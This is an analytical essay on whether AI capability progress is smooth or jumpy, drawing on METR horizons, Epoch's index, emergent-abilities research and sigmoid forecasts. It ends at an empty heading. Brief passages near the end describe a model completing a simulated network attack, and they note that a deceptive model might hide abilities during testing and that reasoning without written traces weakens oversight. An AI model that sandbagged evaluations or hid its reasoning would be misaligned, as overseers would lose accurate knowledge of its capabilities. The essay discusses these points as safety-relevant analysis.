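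METR's data show a speed-up of about the same size. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five index points. By that rule, the horizon would double every seven and a half months at 7.9 points a year and every four months at 15. The first figure is close to METR's long-run estimate, and the second is close to the four months that several groups have estimated since. This agreement makes it less likely that the speed-up is a quirk of one test suite, but it is weaker confirmation than it looks because the rule itself comes from comparing the two series, and both rely mostly on tests that a computer can mark.

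### What unreleased models add

METR's tracker and Epoch's index mostly cover models that the public can use, while the companies have stronger ones in-house. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of Epoch's index. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year on Epoch's index, which is at most a mild acceleration.

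Anthropic's own data show a sharper acceleration. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company and published their findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that capability on Anthropic's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that progress had sped up by a factor of about two, though anything from 1.3 to 3 was possible.

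Including unreleased models also changes the shape of the curve. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. With the internal models included, he thinks that explanation no longer fits and the slope itself has steepened. Whether progress looks like a jump or an acceleration can therefore depend on a few data points that outsiders normally never see.

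The factor of two is uncertain. METR says that the earlier rate may have been unusually low and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement, although more automation of research could also make the estimate too low. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that catches up must improve faster than the frontier, whose own pace may have hardly changed. Catching up would fit the much smaller difference in OpenAI's figures, but it wouldn't explain continued acceleration once Anthropic was in the lead.

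Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much", and METR's own Ajeya Cotra called for far more and better concrete evidence. The result should be taken seriously because it is the judgement of people who saw the data, but it is a poor basis for an exact doubling time.

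### How the choice of scale makes or removes a jump

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% when the test launched in late March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, an increase most people will see as a leap.

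Percentages are a misleading scale for judging whether progress is smooth, because a score can't fall below 0 or rise above 100. The usual alternative is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. Log-odds are also the natural scale for Epoch's index, because its formula sets the log-odds of the expected score equal to α · (C − D), which rises linearly with capability C. The three ARC-AGI-3 scores have log-odds of −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5.

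| Scale | March to July | July to September | Astra compared with the March-to-July pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 7.4 a month | 24 a month | 3 months ahead |
| Doublings of the score | 1.5 a month | 0.8 a month | 3 weeks behind |
| Log-odds | 1.1 a month | 1.0 a month | A few days behind |

The same three scores therefore show progress speeding up, slowing down or holding steady, depending on the scale. An honest analyst has to choose the scale before looking at the results, for reasons independent of them. The link to Epoch's formula is such a reason, but only if the formula describes this test well.

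Three points are too few to establish a trend, and the steady rise of about one unit a month depends on which dates and scores are used. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%, was already on METR's tracker by 20 February. If that score is dated from the model's release instead of the test's launch, as it would be under METR's method, the rate between the first two points drops to about 0.8 units a month and the series speeds up slightly. Small differences between very low scores also become large on this scale. ARC Prize first reported the best score at launch as 0.37%, for a Google model, and the difference between 0.37% and 0.5% is 0.3 units.

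The software around the model can matter more than either. Astra's 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, the program ARC Prize uses to connect models to the test for like-for-like comparisons. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9%, or 6.9 in log-odds, with another harness that had features OpenAI designed for managing the model's memory. Compared with Opus 5's score in July, that result would put Astra more than five months ahead of the earlier pace. Comparing scores across harnesses therefore shows a large jump, but part of it comes from the software rather than the model.

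### Why the averages look smooth

METR fits its trend to record-setting models. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani note that METR had evaluated 28 models and labelled 15 of them state of the art; they fit an S-shaped curve to the same 15. A series of records can't fall, and it leaves out failed projects and disappointing releases. Using only records is right for measuring what the best available system can do, but it hides some of the unevenness in development. METR also warns that its tracker is not a complete list of the most capable models. As of its last logged update, in May, it lacked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

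Ge and colleagues also cite METR's R² of 0.98, a measure of fit on which 1 means that every point lies on the line. That sounds like very smooth progress. But R² compares the scatter around the line with the whole range of the data, and the horizon has grown from seconds to hours. If s is the spread of the release dates, the typical distance of a model from the line, measured in time, is

s · √((1 − R²) / R²)

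The release dates of the 15 models have a standard deviation of about 1.9 years, so even with an R² of 0.98, a typical model is more than three months ahead of or behind the trend.

Averaging also hides jumps. Suppose an index is the plain average of 40 tests, and a new model scores 90% on one test where its predecessor scored 10%, with no change on the rest. The index rises by two points. METR's horizon hides similarly large differences between tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. The smooth curve METR fits to such results describes the suite as a whole rather than performance on any one task.

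OpenAI has published a measure on which its progress was anything but even. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability p to each word or word fragment that actually comes next, its perplexity is

exp(−average of ln p)

and lower is better. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. Over most of that flat stretch, Epoch's index rose from 125.8 to 150.

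Both pictures can be right. Perplexity measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Zvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason at length before they answer. If he is right, the index rose steadily because one method took over when another stalled, which is how Kurzweil thought long trends survive. That gives some reason to expect continuity, but a replacement may not always be ready, and two methods may improve at the same time. The graph may also be misleading. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI trends, worries that its shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of unseen text.

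People can cite the index to call AI progress smooth or perplexity to call it jumpy, but their choice of measure isn't evidence if they make it after seeing the curves. Yudkowsky objects to the perplexity graph because nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. The same objection applies to the index, since we can't tell from a forecast of 180 points what a system with that score will be able to do.

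Progress looks slower on real work inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates that at 80% reliability the agents could handle tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The horizons inferred from Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

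If Naam is right, the smooth exponential comes partly from using tidy, self-contained tests. But his comparison has a serious weakness, because researchers may give harder work to better agents, which would make improvement look slower than it was. OpenAI itself cautions that the mix of tasks may have changed. A fixed test avoids that problem but is less like real work.

### How well the trends have predicted new results

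Some measures were in place before the results came in, which is the best reply to the charge that they were chosen afterwards. Epoch estimated its slope of 15 points a year from data that ended in December 2025. Nine months later, Astra scored within a point of the value this slope predicts from GPT-5. That is a success for the straight line, but it is only one result, and a similar forecast made a few years earlier would have failed because the slope changed in 2024.

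METR's seven-month doubling time was less accurate. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute horizon on the original tasks, it predicts 137 minutes for November 2025. METR measured 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though with an interval wide enough to include the prediction. On the new tasks, the same calculation predicts 146 minutes, but METR measured 320, with an interval that excludes the prediction. The horizon kept growing, as the trend predicted, but after nine months it was about twice as long as predicted. METR had warned in 2025 that growth might already be faster.

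Forecasts for single tests have done worse. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores of June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. The error is still large on a log-odds scale, where the rise was nearly four times what they expected. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, where they expected 57.1% and the best system got 67.5%. But they were too optimistic about how well systems would recognise images altered to fool them, predicting 70.4% when the actual result was 66.6%.

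A more recent forecast, made by extending a trend, was too low. Think Fast measured time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out any reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, its median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Less than half a year after the data ended, Astra had reached or come close to a level that the trend placed about three years away. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the suite, and the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes exceeds the forecast for 2028, and neither METR's horizon nor Epoch's index showed any sign of a break this large.

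Experts who do more than extrapolate trends have also tended to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI development by only 15% to 30% in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies a considerably larger speedup.

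The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been too fast on one measure and too slow on another. In its original fast scenario for coding, AI would by late 2026 complete tasks that take people months. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates from Anthropic's index that the best available models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours, about a working week. But Zvi estimates that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the same scenario.

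## Whether a smooth average hides jumps in particular abilities

A combined score such as Epoch's index can rise smoothly while almost every ability in it jumps, as long as the jumps come at different times. So how much the next AI system could surprise people depends on how the separate abilities grow, and researchers have argued about that since 2022.

### How steep curves add up to a smooth one

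Suppose a system's success rate on each of ten abilities climbs from 5% to 95% within a year, the first in year 1, the second in year 2, and so on. The success rate on ability k after t years is σ(6 · (t − k + ½)), where σ is the same function as in METR's and Epoch's formulas.

| End of year | Ability 4 | Ability 5 | Ability 6 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
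| 4 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 60% |

The average rises in a straight line, but people whose safety depends on ability 5 see almost no sign of that ability until the end of year 4, and near-mastery a year later.

The smoothness comes from the staggered timing. If abilities 5 to 8 all depended on the same missing piece and rose together in year 5, the average would jump by nearly 40 points that year and then hardly move for three years. The number of abilities matters too. If 100 abilities each jump in a random year of one decade, a typical year has 10 jumps, give or take 3. With 1,000 abilities, it has 100, give or take about 10. An index with more tests will therefore look smoother, even if the score on each test jumps abruptly.

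Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models really do learn this way. Their theory concerns the loss, a model's average error in predicting text, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. Loss follows scaling laws, formulas by which it falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power. In the theory, a model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) outlines how a smooth curve follows. If text calls for the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), then a model that has learned the first n skills still has an avoidable loss proportional to

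1/(n+1)^(1+a) + 1/(n+2)^(1+a) + … ≈ 1/(a · n^a)

When a is 1, this is about 1/n. A model with 100 skills has a tenth of the avoidable loss of a model with 10, and a chart with two logarithmic axes shows a nearly straight line, even though each skill arrived in a single jump. The hundredth skill removes only about 1% of the remaining avoidable loss, so a rarely used skill, dangerous or not, could appear while barely changing the total.

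The theory held on toy datasets. For real language models, Michaud and colleagues automatically sorted behaviour into skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow the pattern the theory requires. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) mentions other researchers' explanations for the order of learning, in which skills build on one another and learning one leads to learning the next. Jumps could then more easily bunch together and show up in the average. The paper also cites Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the mean had obscured.

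### The dispute over emergent abilities

The debate began with results much like those in the table. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compared the loss to a seasonal average and particular abilities to the daily weather, which is much harder to forecast. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On the MMLU exam, where guessing would earn 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. Ganguli and colleagues worried that predictable loss makes it safer to invest in a larger model, even though the developer still doesn't know what the model will be able to do.

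*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability, which is one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a chart, performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above it. One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the redesign they had suggested, after training with about eight times as much computing power. So even a model's own developers could wrongly conclude that an ability required a new approach when more scale was enough.

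Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring could make abilities seem to jump, because a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide many small improvements until the whole answer is right. They checked six emergent tasks and found that the models' loss on the correct answers fell even while their scores stayed near chance. But this didn't let them predict when the scores would rise, and some jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests, where the need to get a long answer entirely right can't be the reason.

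In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a general explanation. Suppose that a model with N parameters gets each word fragment, or token, right with probability

p = exp(−(c/N)^a)

where a and c are positive constants. This rises smoothly with N. If a test requires L tokens in a row and the errors are independent, then

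chance of a perfect answer ≈ p^L

average number of wrong tokens ≈ L · (1 − p)

As models improve, the number of wrong tokens falls gradually, but the chance of getting every token right in a long answer stays near zero and then rises sharply. A test with too few questions can also make a small ability look absent. A model that answers correctly once in a thousand times will get every question on a 100-question test wrong about nine times in ten.

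Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit ones. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, performance that had seemed to jump improved smoothly. Using more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from which many of the claimed examples came, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that annotators had marked. The researchers also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

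If each answer to the three-digit additions has three digits, the formula gives per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93% for success rates of 1%, 8% and 80%. The rise from 43% to 93% is still large, but the better model had 13 times as many parameters, and a model of intermediate size might have scored in between.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci argue in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025, since updated) that this explains too little. They object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. This is true but doesn't refute Schaeffer and colleagues, who needed to show only that something underneath the jump improves smoothly. A better objection is that, according to the survey, the BIG-Bench analysis counted a result as emergent only if its suddenness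 score exceeded 100, though four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5.

Some jumps also remain when scoring is not all-or-nothing. Wei and colleagues found jumps in four tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, even when they gave partial credit. Berti and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and scored the probability that each gave to the right answer. Performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam still stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level, then rose abruptly. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains many, perhaps most, of the early examples, but not all.

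### How chance in training produces jumps

Both camps had usually looked at only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into those that could do it and those that couldn't, with few in between. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

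A developer who trains one model of each size can't see that gradual change. If the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 50% and 90% at three successive sizes, the developer will see a single clean jump from failure to success 81% of the time. Half of those jumps will occur at the middle size and half at the largest, by luck.

The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss, so harsh scoring did not create them. In a more realistic experiment, they found the groups again. They reset the last layers of a language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, some runs scored near zero on MMLU and the others at least 25%. A model three times as large reached about 25% or more in every run. However, guessing alone scores 25%, so much of this jump consisted of learning to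 answer in the required format. Their experiments also support the existence of a true threshold, because no model with fewer than three layers could add the longer numbers. But that threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of sudden jumps in ability. They used 50 training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to notice that a sequence was repeating and continue it. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, at different points in training, and the probability of the right answer rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the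 next.

The jump coincided with a change in attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the model just after the jump into the model just before it, the earlier model gained most of the new ability, an effect that a change of scoring can't produce. In a simpler experiment, a small network was trained to compute 16 outputs, each from three of 16 inputs. Its total loss fell in sudden drops separated by long plateaus, and each drop came when the network learned which inputs one of the outputs needed. When the researchers steered its attention towards the right inputs, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

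These models are tiny by today's standards, and nobody can afford to train hundreds of copies of a leading one to check whether it behaves the same way. But the experiments reconcile some findings that seemed to conflict. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang compared 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of them. An average over thousands of models should look gradual even if each model acquired its abilities in jumps, for the same reason the average of the ten abilities looks gradual.

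### How well loss predicts particular abilities

If developers could predict each ability from the loss, jumps would be less worrying, because they would at least come on schedule. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had proposed the formula

score = a · exp(c · x) + b

where x is the model's error in predicting a reserve of unseen text. The formula described 18 of the tasks well, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or broke through suddenly.

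Sudden breakthroughs are only one of the five kinds of irregularity, so the 61% figure is not the share of abilities that jump. The pattern also depended on how the researchers ran the test. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and three of them behaved differently between the two. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean trend in the other. On a reading test, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in loss to reveal one. Even the choice of unseen text could reverse which training data appeared better.

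In October 2026, Lourie, Cho and colleagues gave a more hopeful account of the loss itself in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They used models of 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of larger ones, and found that the scaling law could disappear if researchers tuned the training settings badly. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size gave no usable law, but trying 256 gave an accurate one. Careless tuning may therefore explain some of the disorder in earlier studies of loss. Even so, they conclude that a better choice of score can reduce the irregularity in particular tasks but can't eliminate it. They rely instead on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their loss is the same, even if nobody can name those abilities in advance.

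This helps developers compare two designs, but they can't use it to predict what a model with a lower loss than any before it will be able to do. It also works only if the training data stays the same, which rarely happens from one commercial model to the next. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had matching perplexity but very different abilities after the kind of text changed. Loss also describes only pretraining, so it can't account for abilities that models gain in later training.

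### When only the complete task counts

If a task takes 32 steps in a row, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p^32.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task | Average number of failures in 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 3.2 |
| 95% | 19% | 1.6 |
| 98% | 52% | 0.6 |
| 99% | 72% | 0.3 |

An improvement from 90% to 98% at each step looks modest, but it makes complete success about 15 times as likely. Schaeffer and colleagues would rightly say that the jump comes from scoring the task as a whole. In many situations, though, the world scores the task that way too. A burglar who gets past every lock except the one on the safe leaves without the money. Wherever harm requires the complete task, the danger rises as steeply as the all-or-nothing score, however smoothly the steps improve. (Some incomplete attacks do harm as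 well, and for those a score with partial credit is the better guide.)

Someone who had tracked the smooth rise in the success rate per step from 90% to 95% could still have predicted roughly when success on the whole task would become likely. The prediction would need precise data, because success rates of 93% and 97% per step correspond to 10% and 38% for the whole task.

Real steps are rarely independent. If all 32 depend on the same piece of knowledge, a system will tend to complete all of them or none, so its success rate on the whole task will be close to its rate on one step. Real systems can also detect a mistake and try again. If a system has a 90% chance of completing each step on the first try, one independent retry after each failure would raise its success rate per step to 99% and its success rate on the whole task from 3% to 72%. A single new ability, detecting its own errors,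 could therefore produce a large jump in a system's performance even if its first-try success rate stayed the same.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses an exercise of this length, a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10.

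If the steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 3 times in 10 would imply a 96.3% success rate per step, and 6 in 10 would imply 98.4%. If each attempt also ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply 95.3%. The difference between Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview could then be as small as one percentage point per step. But a model that always got stuck at step 17 would also average 16 steps, and it would never finish. So the average doesn't show how close Opus 4.6 was to completing the exercise.

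The samples are also small. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six successes with a rate from 26% to 88%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and finished nine times between them, the later one would be at least three successes ahead about 18% of the time by chance. The more important result is that a model finished the whole exercise at all.

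In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the Institute reported that cyber ability had exceeded its earlier trends. Gary Marcus pointed out that Mythos Preview was near the trend on Epoch's capability index. Both can be right, because a model may advance at the usual rate on average and much faster in one field. The difference may not even require a specific improvement in hacking. If the chance of completing an attack follows a formula like p^32, steady progress in general reliability would keep the model on trend on the index but put it far above a trend for completed attacks.

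Marcus's point is a good answer to anyone who takes Mythos Preview as proof that AI as a whole leapt ahead. But people who run a hospital's computers can take no comfort from it, because they have to defend against what the model can do in their network, whatever its average on other tests.

### Far above human level at some things

Another argument for sudden change is that a machine good enough to replace a person completely will be far better than people at some parts of the job. For example, a self-driving car safe enough for every road may be much better than any human driver at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety could improve suddenly when such cars become common. AI Impacts gives this argument little weight.

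Suppose a job needs five abilities, and a system starts at 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1 times the human level in them. If each ability doubles every year, the system becomes adequate at the whole job after four years, when its weakest ability reaches the human level and its strongest is at sixteen times that level.

AI Impacts replies that large jumps have been rare even though such replacements are common, and that people don't usually have to wait for a complete replacement. Computers became good at navigation long before they could drive, and drivers used them to find the way, so self-driving cars won't suddenly improve navigation. Similarly, programmers already benefit from AI's strengths in coding while making up for its weaknesses.

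AI Impacts admits that this reply doesn't cover every ability. A computer may react much faster than a person, but a human driver can't use that speed. Speed could matter a great deal in AI. Suppose each of a project's ten steps takes a person an hour and an AI one minute. With eight steps automated, the project takes 128 minutes. With nine it takes 69, and with all ten it takes 10. Automating the last step speeds up the work almost sevenfold, more than any earlier step did, because until then the project still had to wait an hour for a person. The uneven-skills argument is therefore weak where people can use the machine's strengths, but much stronger where one remaining weakness means a human is still needed.

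Today's AI systems are uneven, often called "jagged". In late March 2026 the best AI score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that people can solve, was at most 0.5%. Within weeks, Mythos Preview was finishing a 32-step attack on a simulated network. Sun and Wang compared thousands of models and found that scores on tests of general reasoning and knowledge tended to go together, but that scores on mathematics and truthfulness varied more independently. Better general reasoning sometimes went with worse results on those two.

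The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons is another sign of unevenness. If a system's success depended only on task length, it would complete nearly every task below some length and fail nearly every task above it, so the two horizons would be close together. If the log-odds of success fall by b each time task length doubles, the 50% horizon on METR's type of curve is 2^(ln 4 / b) times as long as the 80% horizon. OpenAI's published success rates for its own research tasks allow a rough estimate, if 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two ranges of task length.

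| OpenAI's agents on real research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure agrees with Naam's estimate of 16 minutes. In seven months the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold and the 80% horizon only about 1.3-fold, so the ratio between them rose from four to eight. Each column is based on only two success rates, and the 80% horizon is far below the range they cover. OpenAI's warning about the changing mix of tasks also applies here. Still, the estimate suggests the agents learned to do many more long tasks some of the time without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

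The horizon that matters depends on who is using the system. A company that wants an AI to handle its accounts needs a success rate well above 80%, while an attacker who can try again may need only one success. At 30% per attempt, as in the Institute's first result, an attacker making ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time, although in a real network the early failures might alert the defenders. Harmful uses may therefore become practical while the system is still too unreliable for the most valuable legitimate ones.

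### Which abilities matter for risk

An AI can also be dangerous without having every human ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has remarked that it need only surpass enough of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) discusses five dangerous abilities: deception, awareness of its own situation, power seeking, the ability to copy itself to other computers, and agency. It notes that there are many more, such as persuasion and writing malicious software. Several of these may grow out of skills that developers improve on purpose. For example, an AI that writes better code may also be better at writing code to replicate itself.

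Neither METR's time horizon nor Epoch's index measures any of these abilities separately. The UK AI Security Institute tracks cyber ability separately, which is how it could see that progress there had exceeded expectations. Think Fast's measure of how well models work without written reasoning also matters for safety, because people can read a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing. GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of the earlier trend on that measure, but not on Epoch's index. People who relied on the average would have missed both changes.

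Deception is much harder to track. Grey and Segerie define it as a mismatch between what a model represents internally and what it outputs, so a test of its answers alone can't establish it. A model that was good at deception might also hide the ability during the test. Other abilities go unmeasured because nobody thinks to look for them. Ganguli and colleagues describe a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Players found that the right prompts could get it to talk about anything, so a product designed for one purpose gave access to everything the model could do.

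Evaluators can catch some jumps earlier if they score individual steps, record how much probability a model gives to the right answer, and repeat each test many times. Repetition matters most for dangerous tasks that a model seems unable to do. If a model fails all ten attempts at a 32-step task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and its success rate at each step could be 96%.

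## Whether the curve will keep its shape

METR's time horizon and Epoch's capability index both changed slope around 2024, and they could again. People will have more time to respond than the present trend suggests if growth flattens, and less if it steepens. Either change is hard to see at first.

### Why an early sigmoid looks exponential

A sigmoid climbs slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. The total number of cases in an epidemic often follows one, because the infection eventually runs out of people to infect. The usual formula is

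f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r the growth rate at the start and m the inflection point, the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling and begins to bend over. Long before m, the formula gives almost exactly the exponential K · e^(r(t − m)). At every date the sigmoid equals that exponential multiplied by 1 − f/K, so the two separate only as the sigmoid nears its ceiling.

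| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Distance below the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.01 doublings |
| 10% | 90% | 0.15 doublings |
| 50% | 50% | 1 doubling |
| 75% | 25% | 2 doublings |

On a logistic curve, a quantity that at first doubles every four months takes about 13 months to go from 10% of its ceiling to 50%, the inflection point, and another six to reach 75%. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.1 doublings wide. A single measurement that imprecise might not reveal the slowdown even six months after the inflection point, though several in a row probably would.

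Early data also do little to determine the ceiling. Two sigmoids whose ceilings differ a thousandfold can look the same as long as both are far below the lower ceiling. Anyone who fits a sigmoid to a trend that has not yet begun to flatten is therefore mostly guessing where it will level off.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's data on 15 record-setting models, the newest released in November 2025. METR had also fitted a sigmoid and put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Their curve's typical error was about 3.5 times smaller than that of METR's exponential.

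The comparison favors the sigmoid, as the paper partly acknowledges. The sigmoid has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. The paper also fits the time horizon itself, whereas METR fits its logarithm. Without the logarithm, a ten-minute error counts the same for a model that handles ten-second tasks as for one that handles two-hour tasks, so a handful of recent models determine the shape of the curve.

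Their second model is more interesting because it offers a cause. It treats the time horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, meaning training an AI to work through a problem at length before it answers. Each follows its own sigmoid. In their fit, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, just after OpenAI introduced reasoning, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. In this model, the overall trend looked exponential because reasoning improved rapidly as base models slowed. The trend would continue only if somebody found another breakthrough as large, and they say that fitting curves can't show whether anyone will.

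They also prove that a product of evenly staggered sigmoids grows exponentially and then levels off. But the logarithm of such a product is a sum of curves that each rise in a straight line and then flatten, so its slope can only fall, whereas the measured trends steepened in 2024. The model they fitted to the data can steepen because it counts reasoning only for models that have it, so the theorem does little to explain the measured trends.

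Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are. They do not claim to have found the true curve, and they call continued exponential improvement plausible.

Scott Alexander was less forgiving in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), which ranks their paper first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids because the next model released landed above their curve. Later results were worse for the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection date and had a horizon of about 2.3 hours on the tasks they used, so the ceiling can't have been much above 4.6 hours. By June 2026, METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, but the change raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55%.

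The two-part model did little better. Its forecast stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until July 2026, and by then the results were well above that exponential. So Ge and colleagues were right that the forecast was fragile, but it turned out to be too low, rather than too high as they had emphasised.

Alexander also cites the United Nations, which kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters who predicted every year that the growth of solar power would slow. He picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts succeed. He also gives a counterexample, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine, each with its own sigmoid, and stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour when nobody was willing to pay for the next generation.

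### Patience that rests on limits

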